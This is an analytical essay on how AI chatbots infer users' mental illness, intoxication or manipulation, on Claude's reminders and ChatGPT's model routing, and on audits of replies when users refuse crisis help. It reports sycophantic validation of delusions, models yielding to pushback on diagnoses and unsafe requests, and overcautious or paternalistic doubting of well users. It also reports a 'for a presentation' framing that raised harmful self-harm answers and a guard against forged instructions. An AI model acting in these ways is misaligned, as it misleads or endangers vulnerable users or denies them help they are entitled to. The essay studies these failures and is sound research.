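### Psychosis and mania

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares amount to at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

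To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and measured how often they occurred in its traffic. Outside clinicians endorsed the conditions it chose to focus on. The company called the analysis initial and warned that the numbers might change significantly as its methods improved. It didn't publish the sensitivity or specificity of its detection with the estimates.

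The estimates are hard to interpret without those two figures. A detector that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 well users would produce an estimate of 0.07% even if nobody on ChatGPT were psychotic or manic.

Critics have made the opposite complaint, that OpenAI's numbers are too low. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder together affect about 1% of people, and about one adult in twenty has suicidal thoughts in a given year. If ChatGPT's users resemble the general population, OpenAI's detection appears to miss most of those affected.

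The gap could exist even if OpenAI detects every visible sign. Most people with bipolar disorder are not manic in any particular week, and someone who is may only ask ChatGPT for a recipe. The suicide figure covers explicit planning or intent, which is much rarer than suicidal thoughts. But this doesn't show that the detection works, because OpenAI can't count the affected users it misses by looking only at chats. It would need people whose condition is known from another source, such as volunteers who share both their medical records and their messages.

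OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a model's reply was desirable. They were not judging whether the user was ill. If they found half of the replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

Other studies have found similar disagreement about chatbots' replies. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had language models play users with psychosis, mania and other conditions in conversations with chatbots, and asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was. Two clinicians who rated the same exchange agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.41. In *DistressBench* (2026), human graders of crisis responses had a kappa of 0.64 for all their judgements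 pooled, but an average of 0.43 for individual aspects of a response. The paper attributes most of that drop to some aspects being very common or very rare.

This is useful to a user who is complaining about the response. If the nurse says a referral to a psychiatrist was excessive, qualified people may well disagree about whether she is right.

Thomas and colleagues came closest to testing recognition of psychosis, because their checklist includes hearing voices. All four counsellors agreed about which young people reported it, and even the small model was right almost every time. The counsellors found it much harder to agree on hopelessness, which a reader has to infer. A model can probably recognise a symptom that a user states outright. It is less clear how well it can recognise mania from excitement, big plans and lack of sleep, as the nurse's assistant was trying to do.

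### Intoxication

To measure how well a model detects drunkenness, researchers would need messages from people whose blood alcohol they knew at the time of writing. Some researchers have instead trained classifiers on tweets by people who tagged themselves as drunk, which are easier to collect. This work shows that such tweets differ in style from others. But the tags are unreliable because some people claim to be drunk as a joke and many drunk people don't mention it.

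The studies of suicide and psychosis above didn't test for intoxication, so their accuracy figures don't apply to it. The German checklist includes substance abuse, but as a long-term risk factor rather than a sign that the user is currently intoxicated.

A current model can surely understand a user who writes that she has had eight pints. If she doesn't mention drinking, it has little evidence except her spelling, her tone and the time of day. A tired nurse, a person with dyslexia or somebody writing on a bus in their third language may make the same typing errors.

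### Manipulation and distorted judgement

An assistant may suspect that somebody else is manipulating its user. *CRADLE Bench* gives some idea of how hard this is to judge, because its domestic violence category includes emotional manipulation and financial control by a partner. The clinicians' agreement (kappa) on this category was 0.76 in the first round and 0.52 in the second. In the third round, they separated past from ongoing abuse, and their kappa for ongoing abuse was 0.41. Their kappas for rape were about 0.9 or higher. This makes sense, since a writer can report rape as an event, while control is a pattern in a relationship that the reader sees from only one side.

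The assistant's own replies can also distort a user's judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations that users had with Claude in one week of December 2025. The study, led from Anthropic, measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations for three kinds of it, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe:

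- Reality distortion. In severe cases the assistant confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- Value judgement distortion. The user hands moral questions to the assistant, for example by asking it to rule on whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion. The user lets the assistant make or script personal decisions, such as a break-up message to send word for word.

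The most common severe kind was reality distortion, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations. The other two each occurred in between 0.01% and 0.1%. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

Claude also rated how vulnerable each user seemed, the study's closest equivalent to an adverse inference. It gave about one conversation in 300 a severe rating, which meant that the user was in acute crisis or that their capacity to make decisions was severely compromised.

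To check Claude's ratings, Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a loose standard, because "mild" is within one level of three of the four possible ratings. Fifty conversations are also far too few to establish the accuracy of the rarest ratings. If Claude wrongly found severe reality distortion in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% of conversations reported as severe. The study also missed some cases, because the researchers saved money by using a smaller model as a first filter, and it discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

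A roughly accurate rate can be good enough for studying a million conversations. But if a company used the same ratings to restrict individual accounts, each mistake would affect someone who might want to contest it.

The study also shows why a user's satisfaction can't establish whether a conversation was disempowering. People gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to others. About 0.05% of conversations contained signs that a user had come to believe something false and acted on it, and most of these users still believed it.

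In the instructions for rating reality distortion, a user who questions or contradicts the assistant counts as less at risk. This is nearly the opposite of the circularity problem, in which disagreement looks like a symptom. But it matters what the user disagrees with. Some people in the study made matters worse by objecting to Claude's caution about their medical theories until Claude gave in.

Under the same instructions, a statement such as "This is burnout" can count as reality distortion if the assistant makes it too confidently, since it is a factual claim about the user that may be false. By Anthropic's standard, an assistant that told the nurse she was manic would risk distorting her view of reality.

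### Where the mistakes come from

Fiction can look like distress. Sharma and colleagues told Claude not to count knowing role-play as reality distortion. Even so, the study's moderate vulnerability category includes a group of users who wrote long stories about suicidal or abused characters. These users kept control of the story and sometimes pointed out that it was fiction. Only two briefly mentioned real distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma.

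Dark humour causes a related problem, which tests of detectors can miss. *Beyond text*, a study of suicidal posts on Reddit, notes that annotators may misread metaphor, sarcasm and culturally specific phrasing. Its two annotators agreed closely (kappa of 0.95), but they excluded posts whose intent they couldn't determine. A post joking about wanting to die after a long meeting would probably have been excluded, but a system in real use would still have to classify it.

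Annotators can also agree because they follow the same cues. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models*, experts used a list of suicidal keywords to label posts in Amharic and English, and reached a kappa of 0.93. They were also meant to consider context, but the researchers didn't count how many suicidal posts contained none of the keywords. Such cues can be entirely absent when someone uses private language. One Ash user had a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the safety classifier wasn't triggered when the user later wrote only in the code.

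Students, journalists and worried friends ask about suicide for good reasons, but people also invent such reasons to get around safeguards. When Stamatis and colleagues added "This is for a presentation" to requests about self-harm, the share of harmful answers from Kimi K2, a Chinese model, rose from 13% to 58%. Developers therefore have good reason to train their models to give such explanations less weight, but this would make it harder for a student who really is preparing a presentation to clear up a misunderstanding.

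Religious and cultural language is even harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues try to separate people who use astrology, tarot or religious guidance for reflection from those who treat it as fact and let it override, for example, medical evidence. The distinction is sensible, but many believers regard their beliefs as facts. In one of the study's examples of severe distortion, an assistant confirms that a user's dead mother is sending her instructions, including about money. Taking advice from the dead is ordinary in some families, so the assistant would be wrong to infer from the messages alone that the user was psychotic, though it would still be wrong to vouch for them.

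There is little evidence here on whether the systems misjudge some groups more than others. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) looked at tweets by people who said they had ADHD or autism. A human annotator found signs of depression in 74 of 150 tweets and a language model found them in 38. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.28). A researcher reviewed the 71 tweets on which they differed and agreed with the model on 47 and the human on 17, so the human probably saw depression where there was none. These figures don't show whether either would have done better with other people's tweets.

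Sharma and colleagues checked Claude's ratings only on conversations in English, and Thomas and colleagues studied only girls and young women. Even with more varied users, small samples would be too small to reveal most differences between groups. In the Ash test, the judge wrongly flagged five of 594 conversations. If half of the 594 had come from people writing in a second language, there would be perhaps two errors in one group and three in the other. To show that its system treats second-language writers fairly, a company would need to check many thousands of conversations from users who were well.

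A system also makes mistakes when it doesn't know what is normal for a person. The nurse often writes at dawn, for example, and someone else may always write in capital letters. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they couldn't compare it with the same user's earlier ones. An assistant with a memory could compare the nurse with her usual self, but the company would have to keep a record it could use to judge her state of mind, and she may not want that either.

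Expert opinion is the last source of error, and the most awkward one for an appeal, because experts would probably decide the appeal too. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that annotators labelling distorted thinking agreed with a kappa of 0.80 on catastrophising, which has recognisable wording, and 0.62 on "should statements", the rigid rules that people impose on themselves. A nurse who writes that she should have left the hospital years ago may be thinking rigidly or may be right, and a reader couldn't tell which without knowing about her years there.

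### Which responses the figures could justify

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) notes that most evaluations don't report sensitivity and specificity at thresholds that matter to clinicians. The Ash test reports both. In the earlier example of a million users, a detector with those values would have a positive predictive value of about 15%, instead of 12%.

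That is enough for a helpline number on the invented scale, and would also justify a gentler tone or a quick review by a trained person. Human review seems worthwhile because the clinicians who reviewed Ash's flagged conversations agreed about 97% of them.

A flag is nowhere near enough to justify a police visit. Even on Ash, where suicidal thoughts and self-harm are much more common than on a general assistant, only six of the eleven flags were correct. Those six were correct because the person had talked about suicide or self-harm, which is very different from being in immediate danger. Even a company that called the police only for correct flags would send officers to many people who didn't need them.

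For psychosis and mania, a company without published error rates should keep to responses that do little harm when they are wrong. That still leaves its assistant many useful responses. It can decline to confirm that newscasters can read a user's thoughts without deciding that she is psychotic, because the claim is false whoever makes it. It can also describe how a common bank fraud works without concluding that the user has fallen for one, and suggest rereading an angry email in the morning without deciding that the sender is drunk.

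The evidence doesn't support withholding ordinary help, closing an account or telling a relative based only on a software flag. A company that wanted to do any of these automatically would first have to measure how often its flags were wrong among its own users, checking the flags against information from outside the chat.

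## Hidden instructions to watch for mental illness: Claude's reminders and ChatGPT's model switching

When an assistant suspects that a user is mentally ill, the mildest thing it can do is change its tone, which is also the response the user is most likely to miss. In 2025 Anthropic began adding a "long conversation reminder" to lengthy chats with Claude, which included an instruction to watch for mania and psychosis. OpenAI began sending emotionally sensitive ChatGPT messages to a model other than the one the user had picked. Many users found out about these measures by accident.

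### How the reminder worked

A language model works from the whole conversation each time it replies, starting with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company puts at the beginning. After a hundred messages, those instructions are a small and distant part of the text. In October 2025, Anthropic's *System Prompts* explained that the company used the reminder because Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". The company therefore attached the reminder to the end of the user's message, inside labelled tags, and told Claude to follow it where relevant and otherwise continue normally.

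The user's message looked the same on her screen. But Claude's apps can display the model's reasoning before an answer. Fitzgerald reported in *The Long Conversation Problem*, an article for designers, that users could read the instructions there. The passages users copied out match parts of the system prompt that Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 4.1 almost word for word.

Most of the reminder was about Claude's general conduct, not mental illness. Claude was to skip opening compliments, avoid emojis unless the user had used them, point out flaws in dubious theories and break character if a role-play seemed to be confusing the user. It was also to look for "signs that someone may unknowingly be experiencing mental health symptoms" such as mania, psychosis or a loss of attachment to reality. If it noticed any, it was to avoid reinforcing the user's related beliefs and share its concerns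 openly, "without either sugar coating them or being infantilizing". Anthropic wanted Claude to keep watching for these signs even if the conversation had begun harmlessly.

The reminder was meant to refresh Claude's memory, so a user who saw it in the displayed reasoning and concluded from it that Claude thought she was ill was mistaken. But it probably made Claude more likely to reach that conclusion, because it had Claude look for signs of illness again and again. A small chance of error on each message could add up to a large one over the course of the chats that Anthropic was worried about.

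The reminder also combined an instruction to watch for signs of mental illness with one not to flatter people. If the nurse had spent weeks planning her bakery in one chat, Claude might suddenly have stopped complimenting her and started criticising her figures. She could not have told whether it thought she was manic or was only following the instruction about flattery.

### The case for watching long chats

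Anthropic had good reason to worry about long conversations. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's replies to delusional beliefs, argues that the harms emerge over an extended exchange. Each reply can look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows somebody losing touch with reality.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested fifteen models on the same script of thirty messages. The simulated user was in the prodromal phase, the period before acute psychosis, and moved gradually from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. The models' behaviour over the thirty messages fell into four patterns, each harmful in its own way. The paper also cites evidence that a disproportionate number of chatbot-related cases are first episodes of psychosis, so a company couldn't protect these people by monitoring only users with a known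 history of illness.

The test used only one script, in which the user was becoming ill, so it can establish little about how often models wrongly doubt users who are well. A model that suspected everyone of psychosis would never have been late to recognise it. To measure wrongful doubt, researchers would need a matching script in which a well person becomes steadily more excited about an unusual project.

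Enthusiasm and delusion may be hard to tell apart in writing. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin describes cases with clear delusional beliefs but no hallucinations or disordered thoughts. Someone like this can write fluent, organised messages, so coherent writing doesn't rule out delusions, and enthusiasm is only weak evidence of them.

A lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates the harm that can follow when an assistant wrongly trusts that a user is well. Ars Technica (2026) reported that Michael Lines sued the company in July, alleging that weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT had led him to believe that he was Jesus, then that ChatGPT was God, and finally to attempt suicide. According to the report, the logs showed that ChatGPT persisted even after Lines said he was worried he was being delusional.

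Like the nurse, Lines disputed the assistant's apparent view of his mind, but in the opposite direction. People who are well rarely tell a chatbot that they fear they are delusional, so that statement should change its estimate of whether the user is unwell much more than a denial would. An assistant should therefore be much more willing to accept a user's doubts about her own thinking than to dismiss them.

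### What users objected to

Fitzgerald compares the reminder to a restaurant manager telling a waiter over an intercom that a customer has stayed too long, and that the waiter should stop being friendly and watch for signs of trouble. He complains that Claude turned from collaborator to critic halfway through a project and scanned people for symptoms, and that they could not opt out. One user he quotes said that every long conversation ended up being about the reminders.

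This is weak evidence of how common the problem was. The users are anonymous, and Fitzgerald doesn't count them. He also reads the reminder as equating long conversations with mental illness, which the wording he quotes doesn't do. But Anthropic did add an instruction about psychosis to long conversations, so it's easy to see why people made the connection.

Mary Vale, co-founder of a website about AI companions, makes a more detailed complaint in Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, which is partly written in the voice of an AI persona. She recalls a conversation at three in the morning in September 2025 in which Claude treated the persona as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. When she explained at 9:18 what the persona was for, the same model accepted the explanation and apologised profusely.

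Vale thinks the model lacked context at first and then received it. But Claude may have just given in to pressure. No independent person reviewed the conversation, so the apology is very little evidence of which of Claude's two assessments was right. An objection can succeed like this without anyone finding out whether the user was well.

Vale's remedy was to write a document for the model to read at the start of each session, explaining the persona and what she has agreed to. A user can write such a document when she is calm and before anyone doubts her, which is an advantage over arguing with the model late at night. But a person with a long-standing delusion could write one too. The document would be stronger evidence if it contained something a third party could check.

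### What Anthropic changed

Codependent AI repeats second-hand reports that Anthropic toned the reminder down after a petition. The published system prompts are firmer evidence of how the company's standing instructions changed. By January 2026, Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) no longer contained the phrase about sugar-coating or the warning about escalating detachment from reality. Claude was now to watch for any mental-health issue that became clear as a conversation developed, and to avoid condescending assumptions about people's judgement. The prompt also included the sentence protecting reasonable disagreements. In April, Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) also included an instruction to respect users' ability to make informed decisions.

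Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) goes furthest in limiting judgements about mental state. It tells Claude to avoid claims about anyone's mental state, since Claude relies on what the user types and can't verify it, and not to name a diagnosis the person hasn't disclosed. But it also tells Claude to watch for signs of mania and psychosis and to share its concerns.

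Claude can follow both instructions by mentioning the two sleepless nights without using the word "mania". *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) similarly assesses whether a reply labels the user as ill separately from whether it validates a delusion, and a good reply can avoid both. But this tact makes Claude's inference harder to contest. If Claude suspects mania and mentions only tiredness, the nurse will respond to the comment about tiredness and not to the suspicion of mania.

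Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, published on 9 November 2026, still lists the reminder. It tells Claude to assume the person is a capable adult unless it suspects they are a minor, and it keeps the sentence about reasonable disagreements. It lacks Fable 5.1's rule against claims about a person's mental state, so how freely Claude may comment on the nurse's mind could depend on the model she selects.

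Changes in training may have mattered as much as changes in wording. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. It then had both models continue real conversations in which an older Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku changed course in 37% of them and Opus in 10%. These are not success rates, because the sample wasn't limited to conversations that had gone wrong, but Anthropic interprets the gap as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Reducing how often a model wrongly doubts people may well also reduce how often it corrects a conversation that has gone wrong.

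*Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a case where Haiku's firmness was justified. A simulated user doing security work believed that Claude was becoming conscious. Haiku denied this and expressed concern that the user was neglecting sleep and food. The user took its directness as further proof of consciousness, but Haiku held its position. The paper still criticises Haiku for being safe but not warm, and finds it more dismissive than GPT-5.5.

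The user's argument there was circular because it treated a denial as a symptom of the thing denied, and an assistant's argument can be circular in the same way. Claude disagreed about the belief but still offered ordinary help by offering to continue the security work. OpenAI's Iceland example lacked this combination.

Another instruction could make it harder to correct Claude's judgement. Anthropic tells Claude that it will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions, and that Claude should be cautious about tagged text in the user's message that claims to be from Anthropic. This protects Claude against forged permissions. But if a human reviewer decided that the nurse was well, Anthropic might not be able to use a reminder to relax Claude's restrictions, and the nurse couldn't relax them herself. The company would need another way to tell Claude that her appeal had succeeded.

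### ChatGPT's switch to another model

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI argued that they applied safety guidelines more consistently.

Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that was warm and often flattering, noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a router that could switch models for sensitive and emotional topics. It worked message by message, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

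Users protested that they had paid for a choice of model and that OpenAI was overriding it. Some said that mildly emotional messages triggered the switch, and that the company should treat adults as adults. OpenAI kept the router. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that restrictions meant to protect users' mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, and promised to relax them in most cases. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which ended the argument about that model, but the dispute over inferring users' state of mind from their messages continued.

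OpenAI has described the trigger for switching models both as "acute distress", which is a state of mind, and as an "emotional topic", which is a subject. If a user's message about her father's funeral goes to another model, she can't tell whether OpenAI thinks she is in danger or has only classified the topic as emotional. If the company routes by subject, it has made no judgement about her state of mind for her to contest, although she can still object to losing the model she chose.

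Switching models is a mild response, and a low threshold for it seems reasonable if the second model answers just as well. The protest suggests that OpenAI underestimated the harm of wrongly doubting users, because many of them cared a great deal about which model replied. But anger at losing a flattering model isn't good evidence that the model was good for people, and GPT-4o may have been misleading some of the users who most wanted it back.

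### Whether users should see the check

Fitzgerald wanted Anthropic to hide the reminder. He argues that safety mechanisms belong in the background, and that people should not learn that a system is monitoring them unless they have agreed to know. Reading an instruction to watch for signs of psychosis in oneself can be upsetting, and it could be much worse for someone who already believes that machines are passing messages about them.

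But nobody can contest an inference they don't know about. If Claude had become cooler toward the nurse without saying why, she might have decided that her plan was poor, when in fact Claude doubted her state of mind. She could have answered that doubt in one sentence, and her answer might have shown the company that its system mistakes night shifts for mania.

Hidden checks are also hard to keep secret. Claude users found the reminder in the model's reasoning, and ChatGPT users noticed the change in style. Once people know about hidden checks, they may suspect them everywhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, describes hundreds of people whom Claude told to rest, in one case at about 8:30 in the morning. Some guessed that it was a wellbeing feature, and others that Anthropic was saving computing power. An Anthropic employee called it a "character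 tic". If Claude tells the nurse to rest, she can't be sure that it has inferred anything about her.

Fitzgerald's argument favors keeping the checks out of sight, but he also asks for clear information about what changes and why, consent beforehand, and the ability to opt out of particular safety features. A company couldn't provide these while hiding the checks. His objection makes more sense if he is objecting to showing people raw instructions written for a machine, which a company could avoid by giving them a plain explanation instead.

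Visibility has several parts, and the companies provide some without others:

| What the user can learn | Claude's reminder | ChatGPT's switch | Claude's crisis banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the check exists | Yes, from published prompts | Yes, from OpenAI's announcements | Yes |
| That it has affected her chat | By chance, if she reads the displayed reasoning | If she asks which model is answering | Yes |
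| What the system inferred | If Claude shares a concern | No | Only roughly |
| Which messages it relied on | Perhaps, if she asks | No | No |

Publishing the general rules is valuable, and Anthropic does more of it than it has to. The programmer Willison (2026) praises the company for releasing past as well as current prompts, though it does so only for its consumer apps, not for Claude Code or Cowork. Outsiders can use these prompts to trace how the instructions on mental illness changed, but the nurse still can't learn from them whether Claude applied those instructions to her on Tuesday.

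A user would have to rely on Claude for the evidence behind an inference. The Opus 5 prompt tells Claude generally not to quote a user's messages back to her unless she asks, so asking may work. However, the instruction to avoid auditing the conversation is a reason for Claude not to quote them even then.

Keeping evidence secret is easier to justify when people would exploit it. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to reveal which cues led it to refuse a request on child-safety grounds, because an abuser could learn to avoid them. Somebody in crisis might also learn to hide the signs. But the nurse needs to know the cues to explain them, and saying "you mentioned two nights without sleep" reveals very little that a determined person couldn't guess. Some laws may require companies to give reasons anyway.

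A sensible default would be for the assistant to tell the user whenever doubts about her state of mind change the help she gets, and to give the main reason if she asks. Anthropic already does something similar when it switches models for other reasons. Its safeguards redirect some Fable queries, on subjects such as cybersecurity, to Opus 5. Anthropic gives Opus 5 an explanation to share with confused users, including that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. OpenAI could offer a similar explanation when it reroutes a message about a funeral.

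### What the behaviour documents say about a user who disagrees

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution warns Claude against paternalism and tells it to treat a user, by default, as a relatively trusted adult member of the public. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. The constitution also warns that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing a person in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Changing its tone without telling the user is hard to reconcile with that warning.

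Since Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. For the nurse's message, that group would include some people with mania and many more who are tired. This method favours a reply that is useful to both, such as a draft letter with a suggestion to send it after some sleep. It doesn't cover how Claude should revise its judgement when one of those people replies that she is fine.

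In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its *Model Spec* around five values, including human agency, care and the minimisation of harm. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the company treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value. The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions, and an assistant that suspects mania will be inclined to treat the user's case as one. The five values alone don't settle whether it should stop doing so when the user denies being manic.

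The October 2025 version had a more specific rule. If a conversation seemed to be heading against a user's long-term goals, the assistant was to point this out briefly and then, once the user understood the concern, respect her decision. This would work well for the nurse, because the assistant would mention her lack of sleep, she would explain the night shifts, and it would write the letter. But the same document's Iceland example, which concerns possible mania, ends before the user can reply.

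Anthropic comes closest to a rule for that reply with its sentence about reasonable disagreements, which is in Claude's system prompts rather than its constitution. But that sentence doesn't specify which facts should change Claude's mind or when it should stop repeating a concern. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the assistant would have to judge whether the nurse was making an unwise choice or was ill before deciding whether to accept her answer, and that judgement is what she is disputing.

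## What chatbots do when a user in crisis refuses outside help

Anthropic and OpenAI have published little about what an assistant should do once a user has rejected its concern. Researchers have tested one such case, in which a user mentions suicide, the chatbot suggests getting help and the user refuses. Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026 for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026).

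Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from the Columbia scale. Five expressed passive ideation, meaning a wish to be dead, five expressed active thoughts of suicide, and five expressed an intention to act, often that same day. The team used each statement ten times with each chatbot.

If the chatbot recommended contacting any person or service outside the conversation, the simulated user declined, saying "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The script had ten such refusals, and the user sent the next one only if the chatbot recommended help again. A chatbot's persistence was the number of refusals after which it still recommended help. Finally, the user asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

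### What the audit found

The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of them they did so in the first reply. They differed in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent, continuing through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the least, with an average of 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped after the first refusal at least half of the time. In 27% of all conversations, the chatbot still recommended outside help after the tenth refusal.

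Five of the chatbots show how little persistence reveals on its own:

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 99% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76% |

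Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help when the user first refused it, but it asked about the user's safety each time. In three-quarters of conversations, it recommended help again after the user had changed the subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help and hardly ever asked how the user was. Neither approach seems ideal, but a ranking by persistence alone would put Gemini far ahead.

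Nepal and colleagues compared an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and the newer one persisted less in all five pairs. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs, which account for most of the overall decline. It stayed near ten for Gemini Flash and near zero for the two Claude models. The audit can't explain the declines.

Chatbots were modestly more persistent when the user's statement was more serious. After adjustment for which chatbot was used, they kept recommending outside help through 1.26 more refusals when users stated an intention to die than when users expressed passive ideation. Seriousness had a larger effect on whether chatbots returned to the recommendation after the change of subject, which they did in 68% of conversations about intent and 40% of those about passive ideation. The user's choice of chatbot affected persistence much more than what she had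 said.

Only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 replies that urged a user to get help after a refusal included a question about what stood in the way. Yet people have specific reasons for refusing. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user avoided the American crisis line, 988, because it had once checked her location and she feared that a call could bring the police. Repeating the number would not help her, but a chatbot that asked about her reasons could suggest another source of help.

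Chatbots that gave up on outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This finding is less certain than the others because it depends on how a language model classified the replies. In a sample of 200, the study's model found this behaviour in 35%, while Claude Opus 5, used as a check, found it in 14.5% of the replies it could classify.

The team also tested the models without the standing instructions that consumer apps add. Anthropic's instructions for the Claude app discourage asking safety-assessment questions of people who may be in crisis, so app users might not get the questions Claude asked in all of these replies.

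### Refusing help and disputing the crisis

The users in the audit reject the chatbot's response, but they never claim that it has misread them. They have plainly said that they want to die or have thought about suicide, and when they refuse help with statements such as "Talking to someone else isn't going to fix this", they accept that something is wrong. A refusal is no reason to think a user is safer, and people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Nepal and colleagues therefore find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal.

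A user who explains that she was quoting a song gives the chatbot a reason to think she is safer. The audit can't show whether Gemini would keep offering her a helpline. It also can't show whether Claude would stop because of her explanation or merely because she objected.

To test whether a chatbot drops its concern only because a user objects, researchers would need matched pairs of users. Both would send the same worrying message and the same objection, such as "You've got me wrong, I'm fine," but one would be well and the other would be hiding a crisis. No model could tell them apart from identical text, but if it asked a good question, their answers would reflect their different circumstances. The researchers would then compare how often the model dropped its concern about the well users and about those in danger. If the two rates were the same, the objection would be working purely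 as pressure.

Some parts of the experiment already exist. Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated users who played down their symptoms, and also healthy users who made the same kinds of request. They scored harms such as validating a distorted belief, but not how often a chatbot treated a healthy user as ill. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) includes a suitable written case, in which a man has withdrawn from his colleagues, sleeps more than he used to and says he is just in a reflective phase. The case is meant to depict bipolar disorder, but a healthy man could say the same. Denial simulated by one language model may be easier for another to detect than real denial, so a stronger test would use volunteers whom clinicians had assessed separately.

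### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

Several studies have measured how models revise other kinds of judgement under pushback. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish yielding to pressure, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagreed, from updating on evidence, where it corrects a wrong answer because the user supplied relevant information. An assistant that drops its concern because a nurse says "I'm fine" has mostly yielded, while one that drops it because she mentions her night shifts has updated.

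The closest study to a dispute about mental state concerns medical diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues gave nine models 1,391 cases and had a simulated patient push back three times without adding any symptoms. When the patient expressed mild doubt and named no other illness, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. When the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed, the models changed it in 86%. Many real patients have been dismissed by doctors in this way, but that is weak evidence that they have the particular disease they name.

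Models can become more likely to give in when a user keeps insisting. In *MedPRESS* (2026), models agreed with an unsafe medical request or belief in 5.9% of first replies, and in 75.7% by the end of a series of increasingly insistent messages. The rates could be quite different for a user who feels misread, because the simulated patients were arguing for a diagnosis or treatment rather than against one. A model trained to be careful about suicide may well also be less likely to give in.

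Giving way isn't always a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Let *a* be the share of answers that were right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model then corrected, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandoned. The change in accuracy is:

Δ = (1 − a) × c − a × k

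Pushback raises a model's accuracy when *a*, the share of answers it first gets right, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B began with 66% of its answers right. When it had room for a long reply, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When Lee cut its replies short, it corrected only 12% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly.

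Lee's rule counts both mistakes equally. For an adverse inference, they have the costs *D* (wrongly doubting) and *T* (wrongly trusting), so pushback helps when:

a < (c × D) / (c × D + k × T)

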